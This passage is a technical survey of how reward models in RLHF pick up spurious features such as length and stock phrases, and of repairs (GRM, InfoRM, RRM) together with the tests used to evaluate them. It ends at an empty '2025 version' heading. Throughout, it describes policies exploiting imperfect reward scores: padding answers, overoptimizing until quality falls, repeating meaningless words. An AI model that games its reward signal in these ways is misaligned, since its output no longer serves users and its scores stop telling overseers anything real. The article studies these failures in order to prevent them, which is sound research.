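# Training reward models to ignore spurious features: hidden-state regularization, information bottlenecks and data augmentation

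## How a reward model learns the wrong features, and how a repair is tested

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses and then use its scores to train a language model, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But the scores only approximate human judgment. A reward model often learns features that merely accompany the preferred responses in its training data, such as length or bullet points, and the language model then learns to produce more of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that preference models favoured responses with exaggerated stylistic features in over 60% of cases. Three methods from 2024, GRM, InfoRM and RRM, are designed to keep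 a reward model from learning such features during training.

### From preference pairs to scores

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The network starts out as a trained language model. As it reads a text, it computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, which language models use to predict the next word. Developers add a small output layer, the reward head, which turns the hidden state into a single score. The head usually starts from random values, as Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, while the network beneath it starts with what it learned from text generation.

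The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to labels. Write g for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Then

P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

loss = −log P

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

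The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The loss also never quite reaches zero. At a gap of 3 it is still 0.05, so training can keep widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found a drawback to this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair present in 20 of them, and compared how well the models did on a pair when they had seen it and when they had not. The models mostly memorized easy pairs, where people had expressed a strong preference. It would be better for a model to memorize the hard pairs and generalize to the easy ones.

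### Why the labels leave the answer open

The loss contains no term for quality. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the chosen response is longer than the rejected one in 80% of pairs. A reward model can reach 80% accuracy on this dataset by counting words, without reading the prompt. This also lowers the loss, since a model that always scores the longer response 1.39 points higher has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score.

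Real data is less lopsided. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer around 60% of the time, and at that rate counting words only lowers the loss to 0.67. Length alone is therefore a weak cue, but it is easy to learn and can be combined with others, such as bold type, emojis or a stock opening phrase. Properties like these are called spurious features because they correlate with the labels but are not what people value. Liu and colleagues call the ones that do not depend on the prompt "artifacts".

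The labels may also be unable to separate quality from artifact even in principle. In the extreme case, the artifact equals the quality in every training response. Three scoring rules (twice the quality, quality plus artifact, twice the artifact) then give identical scores and an identical loss, so nothing in the loss favors the first. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes this kind of ambiguity to limited preference data. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that the same feedback supports several interpretations even when data is ample. The extreme case supports their view, since more pairs of the same kind would not help. Pairs in which quality and the artifact favor different responses would help, and ordinary data contains some, since a short response beats a long one in a good share of cases. Those pairs discourage reliance on the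 artifact, but not necessarily enough to eliminate it.

Reward models can learn odd shortcuts. One of the datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. On that dataset, the strongest determinant of the reward model's behaviour was which language model had written the response. The reward model never received that information, so it had to rely on traces of style. On unseen pairs, it gave too much weight to length and to whether the response complied with the request. The main experiments used a model with only about a billion parameters, but a more limited rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

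### What a policy does to an imperfect score

A shortcut does little damage on fresh pairs from the same source. The longer response is still preferred 80% of the time, so the word counter is still right 80% of the time. The shortcut does more damage once a language model, here called the policy, is steered toward responses that the reward model scores highly. There are three common ways to steer the policy.

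Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model to choose a response without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the algorithm maximizes

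average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the starting model.

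DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy, replacing the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the same ratio, the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. A reward model can still be used to choose the training pairs. Liu and colleagues used theirs to pick the best and worst of five responses, then trained on those pairs with DPO.

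If a reward model only counts words, best-of-64 sampling returns the longest of 64 responses, whether or not it answers the question, and PPO trains the policy to pad its responses. Length was a fair guide to quality among the responses that people originally compared, but PPO moves the policy away from producing responses like those.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can rank responses differently. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they scored different responses highest more than half the time. Agreement fell further after PPO had optimized a policy against one of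 them.

If optimization goes on long enough, the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for quality, found that this also happens with DPO and similar methods, and that it follows a curve first fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features involved.

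### Four tests for a repair

The easiest test to run is in-distribution accuracy, the share of held-out pairs from the same source as the training data that the reward model ranks correctly. A repair should not lower it by much. But this test is almost no help in detecting shortcuts, because the same shortcuts work on the held-out pairs. A repair that stopped the model from counting words might even lower this accuracy slightly.

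Out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on preference pairs from a different source than the training data. The usual choice in 2024 was RewardBench, a public set of about 3,000 prompts in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. If a reward model relies on a shortcut that fails on the new pairs, its accuracy falls. But a benchmark can contain shortcuts of its own. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues automatically, found several in RewardBench 2, the successor benchmark. In one subset, meant to test whether a response stays on topic, length and formatting were the main features that distinguished the rejected responses. A repair that only made a reward model score long answers lower could raise accuracy on that subset without improving how the model judges relevance.

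Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that reinforcement learning improves a policy very slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even when every ranking is correct. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. They add that accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading when the benchmark's responses differ from the policy's own.

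Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will work for best-of-n sampling, but for PPO it mainly helps rule out poor reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation, among the top models, between RewardBench scores and performance after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark on which models score about 20 points lower, although part of that drop must come from the format, since guessing gets 25% with four candidates and 50% with two. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. The relationship with PPO results was much weaker. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and a high-scoring reward model often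 failed to help a policy built from a different starting model than its own.

The third test watches optimization as it happens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would be expensive, so a large "gold" reward model takes their place. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model trains on those labels. The policy then optimizes the proxy's score, and the experimenters plot proxy and gold reward against KL divergence. In their experiments the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold reward rose at first and later fell as optimization against the proxy went on. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows

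d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is not the penalty coefficient above). For best-of-n the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, and anything beyond that is overoptimization. They had settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. A successful repair moves the peak further out, or higher, or both.

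For best-of-n, experimenters work out the horizontal axis with a formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

By this formula, n = 16 corresponds to a KL of 1.8 and n = 405 to about 5, the range that Yang and colleagues cover. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is strictly an upper limit. In their counterexample to exact equality, the policy has only two equally likely responses, so its true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound. The formula is close to the true KL when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice among its n samples, which is usually the case for long free-form answers.

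Gold-and-proxy curves test a reward model in conditions closest to its real use, but they are easy to over-interpret. If the gold model, like the proxy, scores long answers too highly, padding will raise both curves and the plot will not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues worried about this because their evaluator had been trained on the same data as the models under test, so they added a second evaluator that had not. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so one repair's PPO curve should not be compared with another's best-of-n curve. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward at a given KL.

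The amount of training data also matters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reran the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Under that law, ten times as much data allows about 2.3 more units of KL before further optimization stops helping. The gold reward will therefore peak at different KL values for two reward models trained on different amounts of data, regardless of how well the repair works.

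In the fourth test, experimenters plant a spurious feature. Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses and trained reward models on the modified data. They then added the same words to 5, 10, 20 or 50% of a policy's new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. A reward model that ignores the phrase will pick responses containing it about as often as they occur. Any excess comes from the planted phrase, and experimenters can measure it without a gold model.

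This test is the cleanest of the four but also the narrowest, because it covers only one feature that the experimenters already had in mind. Few people would have thought to plant the identity of the model that wrote the response, for example. *DynaCF* (2026) makes a similar criticism of repairs, many of which depend on fixed rules or a predefined list of shortcuts. A stock phrase is also an easy case because it has nothing to do with quality. Length is harder because some questions need a full answer, so a repair has to remove the bias toward long responses while still rewarding length where the question needs it.

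GRM, by Yang and colleagues, and InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues, both act on the hidden state from which the reward head computes the score. RRM, by Liu and colleagues, instead adds training pairs in which the artifacts no longer correlate with the labels.

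## Preserving text generation while training the reward head (GRM)

In GRM, short for Generalizable Reward Model, Yang and colleagues train a network to keep predicting text while it learns to score responses. (Newer work such as *RM-OPD* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of reading a score from the hidden state.)

### How a random head distorts the network

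In ordinary training with a reward head of one linear layer, the score is w · h, where h is the hidden state and w is the head's weights. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected response's hidden state the opposite way. The push weakens as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. At the start of training, w is a random direction unrelated to quality, so the network begins changing its features to fit an arbitrary direction. This can work on the training pairs and still damage features that the model needs for other text. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022, mostly on image classifiers.

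Yang and colleagues checked for this distortion by freezing the network and training only the head. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model reached 68.8% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, an out-of-distribution set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 65.1% for ordinary training and 71.9% for GRM. Ordinary training did better than freezing on pairs from the training source (66.1% against 62.2%). The two tied on a second out-of-distribution set, human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions, so the evidence for distortion is mixed. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary training beat freezing on both out-of-distribution sets. Distortion therefore seems to matter most when preference data is scarce. Freezing is a poor remedy anyway, because the frozen model stayed below 64% on its own training source even with 400,000 pairs.

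### The added text loss

GRM keeps the network's original output layer, the language head, which predicts the next word. The new reward head sits beside it, and both read the same hidden state. Training minimizes

total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

where the reward loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The text loss rises if the hidden state becomes less useful for predicting words, which limits how far the reward loss can reshape it. The method needs no extra data and no second reward model, and scoring a response afterwards uses only the reward head.

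Yang and colleagues tested three text losses. Here, π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the language head gives to the chosen and rejected responses, π₀ denotes the same probabilities under the starting model, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

DPO: −log σ(β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(r)/π₀(r)])

DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log[π(c)/π(r)])

SFT: −log σ(β log π(c))

The DPO loss needs the starting model in memory as a reference, and a variant without the reference saves that memory. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss only raises the probability of the chosen response. With 400,000 pairs, all three losses gave between 79.2% and 79.8% accuracy on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 76.6% for DPO without the reference and 78.7% for SFT. SFT also needs the fewest resources, so it became the default. The default settings are β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, with a two-layer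 reward head. For a linear head, α = 0.001 worked better.

If a pair has a reward loss of 0.37 and the language head gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50, then β log π(c) is −5 and the SFT loss is −log σ(−5), or about 5.0. The total loss is 0.99 × 0.37 + 0.01 × 5.0, or about 0.42. A longer response with a log-probability of −300 would have an SFT loss of 30, which would contribute 0.30 to the total, nearly as much as the reward loss.

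When z is far below zero, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z. The SFT loss is therefore close to 0.1 times the standard fine-tuning loss, −log π(c), and the default GRM is nearly the same as a version that adds the standard loss with a weight of 0.001. Yang and colleagues also tested that version. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 80.7% on HHH-Alignment, against 78.7% for the default, and 72.0% on MT-Bench, against 73.0%. Since the two objectives are almost identical, gaps of a point or two in these results are probably noise.

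α can also be too large. In the same experiment, raising the weight on the standard loss from 0.001 to 0.005 cut HHH-Alignment accuracy from 80.7% to 72.4%, while accuracy on the training source fell only from 70.8% to 69.7%. A developer who tuned α on held-out pairs from the training source could easily miss the larger drop. With the default loss, α = 0.1 was already too high for good out-of-distribution accuracy, and α = 0 is ordinary training.

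### The derivation, and where practice leaves it

Yang and colleagues derive the text losses by training the reward model against an adversary. For any set of scores, imagine the policy that exploits them best, meaning the one that maximizes its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model then minimizes

reward loss + γ × (the maximum that this policy attains)

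so it pays a price for high scores that a policy could reach without moving far. The best policy has a known form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(score(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels Z and leaves the DPO loss. The adversary's maximum is the average of β log Z. Only differences between scores affect the reward loss, so Yang and colleagues can shift the scores so that the chosen responses' scores average zero. The maximum then equals the average of −β log[π*(c)/π₀(c)] over the chosen responses. Minimizing this makes the chosen responses more probable, which is supervised fine-tuning.

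In this derivation, the scores completely determine π*. GRM replaces π* with a separate language head that shares only the network producing the hidden state with the reward head. Training can make the language head better at predicting the chosen responses without lowering any score that a policy could exploit, so protection against an adversary no longer follows from the derivation. The change avoids computing Z, which would require summing over every possible response. Yang and colleagues also tried a shortcut that dropped Z and rewarded high scores for chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. But Z is the term that holds down the scores of all the other responses, so this was a weak test of the full objective.

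Yang and colleagues also tried computing the text loss on general web pages, papers and books instead of the chosen responses, which are the default. With 400,000 preference pairs, this did about as well as the default. With 40,000 pairs, it raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 70.3% to 74.5%, half of the default's gain. The adversarial argument gives no reason to train on unrelated text, so this gain supports the simpler explanation that the text loss preserves useful features. The other half may come from adapting the network to the kinds of prompts and responses in the preference data.

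### The 2024 results

The main comparison used Gemma 2B, a small open model, trained on pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. GRM here means the version with the SFT loss, and the ensemble averages the scores of three separately trained reward models.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
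| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The gains on HHH-Alignment are well beyond a point or two. On MT-Bench they are smaller, and with 400,000 pairs the ensemble edged ahead.

On RewardBench, the largest improvement came from Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, where GRM with a linear head raised the average from 68.2 to 78.3. Ordinary training reached 76.3 with ten times the data. The results for Gemma 2B were mixed. With 400,000 pairs, GRM had the best average, 71.5, but label smoothing, which penalizes overconfident predictions, scored higher on reasoning, 77.4 to 69.3. With 40,000 pairs, GRM with a linear head and the DPO loss without a reference averaged 61.7, below the 64.5 of ordinary training.

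Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a much larger dataset. This model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model trained from the same base model on the same data. Most of the improvement was in reasoning, where the new model scored 92.3 and the existing one 86.4.

The gold-reward tests used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 20,000 training pairs. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward of some ordinary proxies leveled off or fell once KL passed 4. With Mistral 7B as the proxy, GRM reached a gold reward of about 1.5, against 0.5 for ordinary training. Under PPO, the gold reward kept rising for GRM but fell early for the other methods. One policy, trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three, ended up repeating meaningless words. GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts and preferred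 the policy trained with GRM 68% of the time with a Gemma proxy and 73% with a Mistral proxy.

These PPO runs had no KL penalty, which makes the test demanding, but GRM's advantage could be smaller with the usual penalty. Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards, while most of the other methods overoptimized more severely than without the flips. Random flips contain no pattern to learn, so this experiment tests how well a method tolerates wrong labels, not whether it ignores a feature that consistently accompanies the chosen responses.

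### What later tests found

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, repeated the gold-reward tests and got weaker results for GRM. With training and test prompts from the same source, GRM's gold reward under PPO rose quickly and then declined. They then trained the reward models on a different dataset from the one that supplied the prompts. With Gemma 2B, GRM's gold reward rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n as KL increased. With Mistral 7B, neither GRM nor ordinary training showed clear overoptimization.

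They also found GRM unstable. At text-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, its RewardBench score varied between about 45 and 65, always below the score from ordinary training. The results at the larger weights are not very informative, because Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too high, and a weight of 1 removes the reward loss from their formula. The failure at 0.01 matters more, because 0.01 is the default and the original results for the same model and amount of data were different. It is unclear from the two papers which result is typical, so a developer who adopts GRM should compare it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs.

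Zhang and colleagues compared GRM with their own method, which also adds a second head that shares the hidden state. Their second head predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity instead of the next word. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, their method averaged 71.0 on RewardBench, against 69.5 for the best version of GRM, and its gold reward kept rising in both PPO and best-of-n tests. It had the advantage of extra information from the ratings, which someone has to supply.

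*RM-Bench* (2024) tests for spurious features more directly by varying style and content separately. The better response is the more detailed one in its easy pairs and the more concise one in its hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues list results for three released GRM models, which scored between 82% and 90% on easy pairs but only 44% to 49% on hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. Of the three, the model with the highest RewardBench score, 90.9, did worst on the hard pairs. Other leading reward models of the time had the same weakness, so GRM did not cause it, but preserving text generation did not remove it. On hard pairs in one of the benchmark's domains, the 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 93.3% and the ordinary model with the same base model and training data scored 93.0%.

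Preserving what the network learned before may also have a drawback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten open reward models, including three GRM models that ranked 20th, 23rd and 40th on RewardBench in September 2025. If reward models inherit value biases from the language models they are built on, a loss designed to protect pretrained features will probably protect those biases too.

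### Controlling the size of scores and hidden states

Hong and colleagues blame overoptimization on a different change in the hidden state. A linear head's score is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. In their experiments the length of w stayed close to 1, so ordinary training widened the gap between scores largely by moving the two hidden states further apart. They argue that the growing spread in the lengths of hidden states makes a model overconfident and unreliable on new text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

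λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

This formula does not directly restrain extreme scores, although Hong and colleagues describe it as doing so. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Even so, hidden-state lengths varied less in the models they trained this way, and the models' rankings agreed better with a gold model's on new prompts and on responses from language models absent from the training data.

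On RM-Bench, a penalty with λ = 0.01 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving the overall score at about 70%. A model that relies less on detail as a cue would be expected to show this pattern, since the cue helps on easy pairs and hurts on hard ones. A policy trained on a reward model with a milder penalty, λ = 0.001, wrote responses about 39% shorter than one trained on an ordinary reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. The "7% increase" that Hong and colleagues report is relative.

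The benefit may not carry over to every setting. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on reward models that handle both images and text. It applied the penalty to each pair's two scores and left it out of the final recipe.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) also examines the distance between the two hidden states. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of a training update depends on this distance as well as on the prediction error, so two similar responses produce a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly. Such pairs often contain the subtle differences the model most needs to learn. Rescaling each pair's update to remove the effect of distance improved accuracy, especially on fine distinctions.

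*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward head's input by converting the hidden state into a set of non-negative factors. The score is a weighted sum of these factors. A penalty keeps most factors and weights near zero, so each score depends on only a few factors and a spurious feature is less likely to contribute. The penalty is a KL divergence from a fixed distribution, the same kind of penalty that InfoRM uses to compress the hidden state.

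## Passing the hidden state through an information bottleneck (InfoRM)

GRM protects information that the hidden state already contains, whereas InfoRM discards as much of that information as it can before the model computes a score. The idea is that length or a stock phrase cannot affect the score if InfoRM has removed all information about it.

### Mutual information and the objective

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In the dataset where the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, knowing which response is longer lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mutual information between length and the label (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

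An information bottleneck compresses an input while keeping what predicts some target. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the idea in 2000, and Alemi and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2016. Miao and colleagues apply it to reward models by maximizing

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the preference label and S is the compressed version of the hidden state, the latent vector. The first term is the information that the latent vector carries about the label. The second is whatever else it carries about the text, and β sets the price of that extra information.

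### From hidden state to score

Nobody can compute these two quantities exactly for long texts, so training minimizes a substitute:

loss = reward loss + β × (KL for the chosen response + KL for the rejected response)

The network processes the prompt and response as usual. A linear layer, the encoder, turns the hidden state into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 128 latent dimensions. For each dimension, the model draws a random number from a standard normal distribution, multiplies it by σ and adds μ. A small network turns the resulting 128 values into the score, and the Bradley–Terry loss is computed from the scores of the two responses in a pair.

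The KL penalty measures how far each dimension's distribution is from a standard normal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one dimension it is

KL = (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) / 2

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a KL of zero, but it is pure noise. To carry information, its mean has to vary with the text or its standard deviation has to shrink. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL is (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) / 2, or about 0.82. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.08 to the loss.

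These penalties add up quickly. A model that encodes nothing has a loss of 0.69 and no penalty, so a well-trained InfoRM's penalty should never exceed 0.69. That limit allows about eight such dimensions across both responses in a pair, out of 256, so most of the latent vector must stay close to noise.

Miao and colleagues chose β from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the number of dimensions from 32, 64 and 128. On one dataset, the largest value of each gave the best results, so the optimum could lie outside the range they tried.

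### Which features the penalty removes

InfoRM's stated aim is to filter out information that is irrelevant to human preference, but in its formula "irrelevant" only means unhelpful for predicting the training labels. A spurious feature that helps predict those labels therefore counts as relevant.

The derivation also replaces I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), all the information that the latent vector carries about the text, because this is easier to bound. The replacement matters less than it might seem. The latent vector depends on the label only through the text, so

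I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y)

and the original objective is the same trade-off with an effective β of 0.091 instead of 0.1. In both versions, a feature survives if it predicts the labels well enough to cover its cost, whether or not people value it.

For a simple cue, we can calculate how well it must predict the labels to survive the bottleneck. Suppose a cue points to one response in every pair and matches the label with probability p. Each nat used to encode the cue then lowers the reward loss by at most (2p − 1)² and adds at least β to the compression penalty. With β = 0.1, encoding the cue can lower the total loss only if p is above about 0.66. Length would survive in a dataset where the longer response wins 80% of the time, since 0.6² is 0.36, but not at 60%, the rate in the data that Liu and colleagues used for RRM, since 0.2² is 0.04. This calculation treats the cue in isolation,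 and real features overlap, but it shows that the features a bottleneck can remove are those that predict the labels weakly or not at all.

The same threshold applies to real quality. If a network can distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one only 60% of the time, a bottleneck with β = 0.1 will discard that signal just as it discards length. Label noise raises the threshold further. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, a cue has to match the true preference about 82% of the time to be worth encoding. This makes it hard for the model to memorize wrong labels but also removes more useful signal, so a developer with noisy data should probably retune β.

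Some information about length may be worth keeping. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, since longer answers often contain more information. A bottleneck can separate useful content from padding only if the training labels distinguish them.

InfoRM's main practical advantage is that a developer does not have to name the spurious feature in advance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used it as a baseline in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The paper included only two baselines in these tests because most other methods either target length or have no public code.

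### The 2024 results

Miao and colleagues first ran a gold-and-proxy test with small Pythia models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies between 70 million and 1.4 billion. The gold model labeled 20,000 pairs, and in one version of the test the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the labels. Under PPO with the ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy's score kept rising, and the flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both the gold reward and the proxy's score kept rising, with or without flipped labels. Adding a KL penalty to PPO helped the ordinary proxy up to a coefficient of 0.001, but stronger penalties reduced the final gold reward. As with GRM, the random flips test only whether the method tolerates wrong labels.

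They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare the policies trained with them. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

| Opponent's reward model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
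| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty in PPO | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The comparison is reasonably fair, because Miao and colleagues tried several learning rates and KL coefficients for the ordinary reward model and reported the strongest result. But InfoRM's margins are smallest on AlpacaFarm, where it practically tied with WARM. AlpacaFarm is the only out-of-distribution set in the table, so better generalization should have been clearest there.

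Accuracy on pairs from the training source rose only slightly, from 73.6% to 73.7% on helpfulness and from 72.3% to 72.7% on harmlessness. It rose more out of distribution, from 65.4% to 66.6% on AlpacaEval and from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter responses on a dozen datasets, and Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. The evidence is indirect because overoptimized policies often repeat themselves, so any method that delays overoptimization will tend to shorten responses, even if the reward model still scores long ones higher. Scoring padded and unpadded versions of the same response would have been a more direct test.

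### The Cluster Separation Index

The latent vector can also help detect overoptimization. Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimized responses often lie far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's latent space. They had GPT-4 identify overoptimized responses by three symptoms: excessive caution, departure from what the user asked, and long stretches of repetitive or meaningless text. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this separation in latent space.

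1. Generate responses from the starting model and from the current policy, and compute a latent vector for each.
2. Group the policy's latent vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know how many there are.
3. For each cluster, find the center and measure the straight-line distance to the nearest response from the starting model.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

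If all 1,000 of a policy's responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the CSI is 200. If 100 break away and form a cluster at a distance of 6, the CSI rises to 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 6, or 780. Because the index is a sum, it is only comparable between checkpoints that use the same number of responses. The published pseudocode treats responses that DBSCAN leaves unclustered as one more cluster, so outliers in different directions can partly cancel out.

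When PPO optimized against an ordinary reward model on the Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. To detect such a jump, the early-stopping rule divides the latest change in CSI by the average of all earlier changes and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. For example, if earlier changes averaged 20, a change of 250 gives a ratio of 12.5 and ends the run. The rule can miss overoptimization that develops gradually, because no single change stands out. It also ignores the direction of the change, so a sudden improvement could stop training too.

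The index depends on InfoRM because the KL penalty pulls all latent vectors toward the same distribution, so normal responses occupy a compact region and unusual ones stand out. The hidden states of an ordinary reward model are more dispersed, and Miao and colleagues found that outliers among them were often normal responses. A developer can still monitor a policy trained on an ordinary reward model by passing its responses through a separate InfoRM. However, the index cannot detect a problem that shows up only in information the bottleneck discards, because responses that differ only in that information have the same latent distribution.

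### The 2025 version

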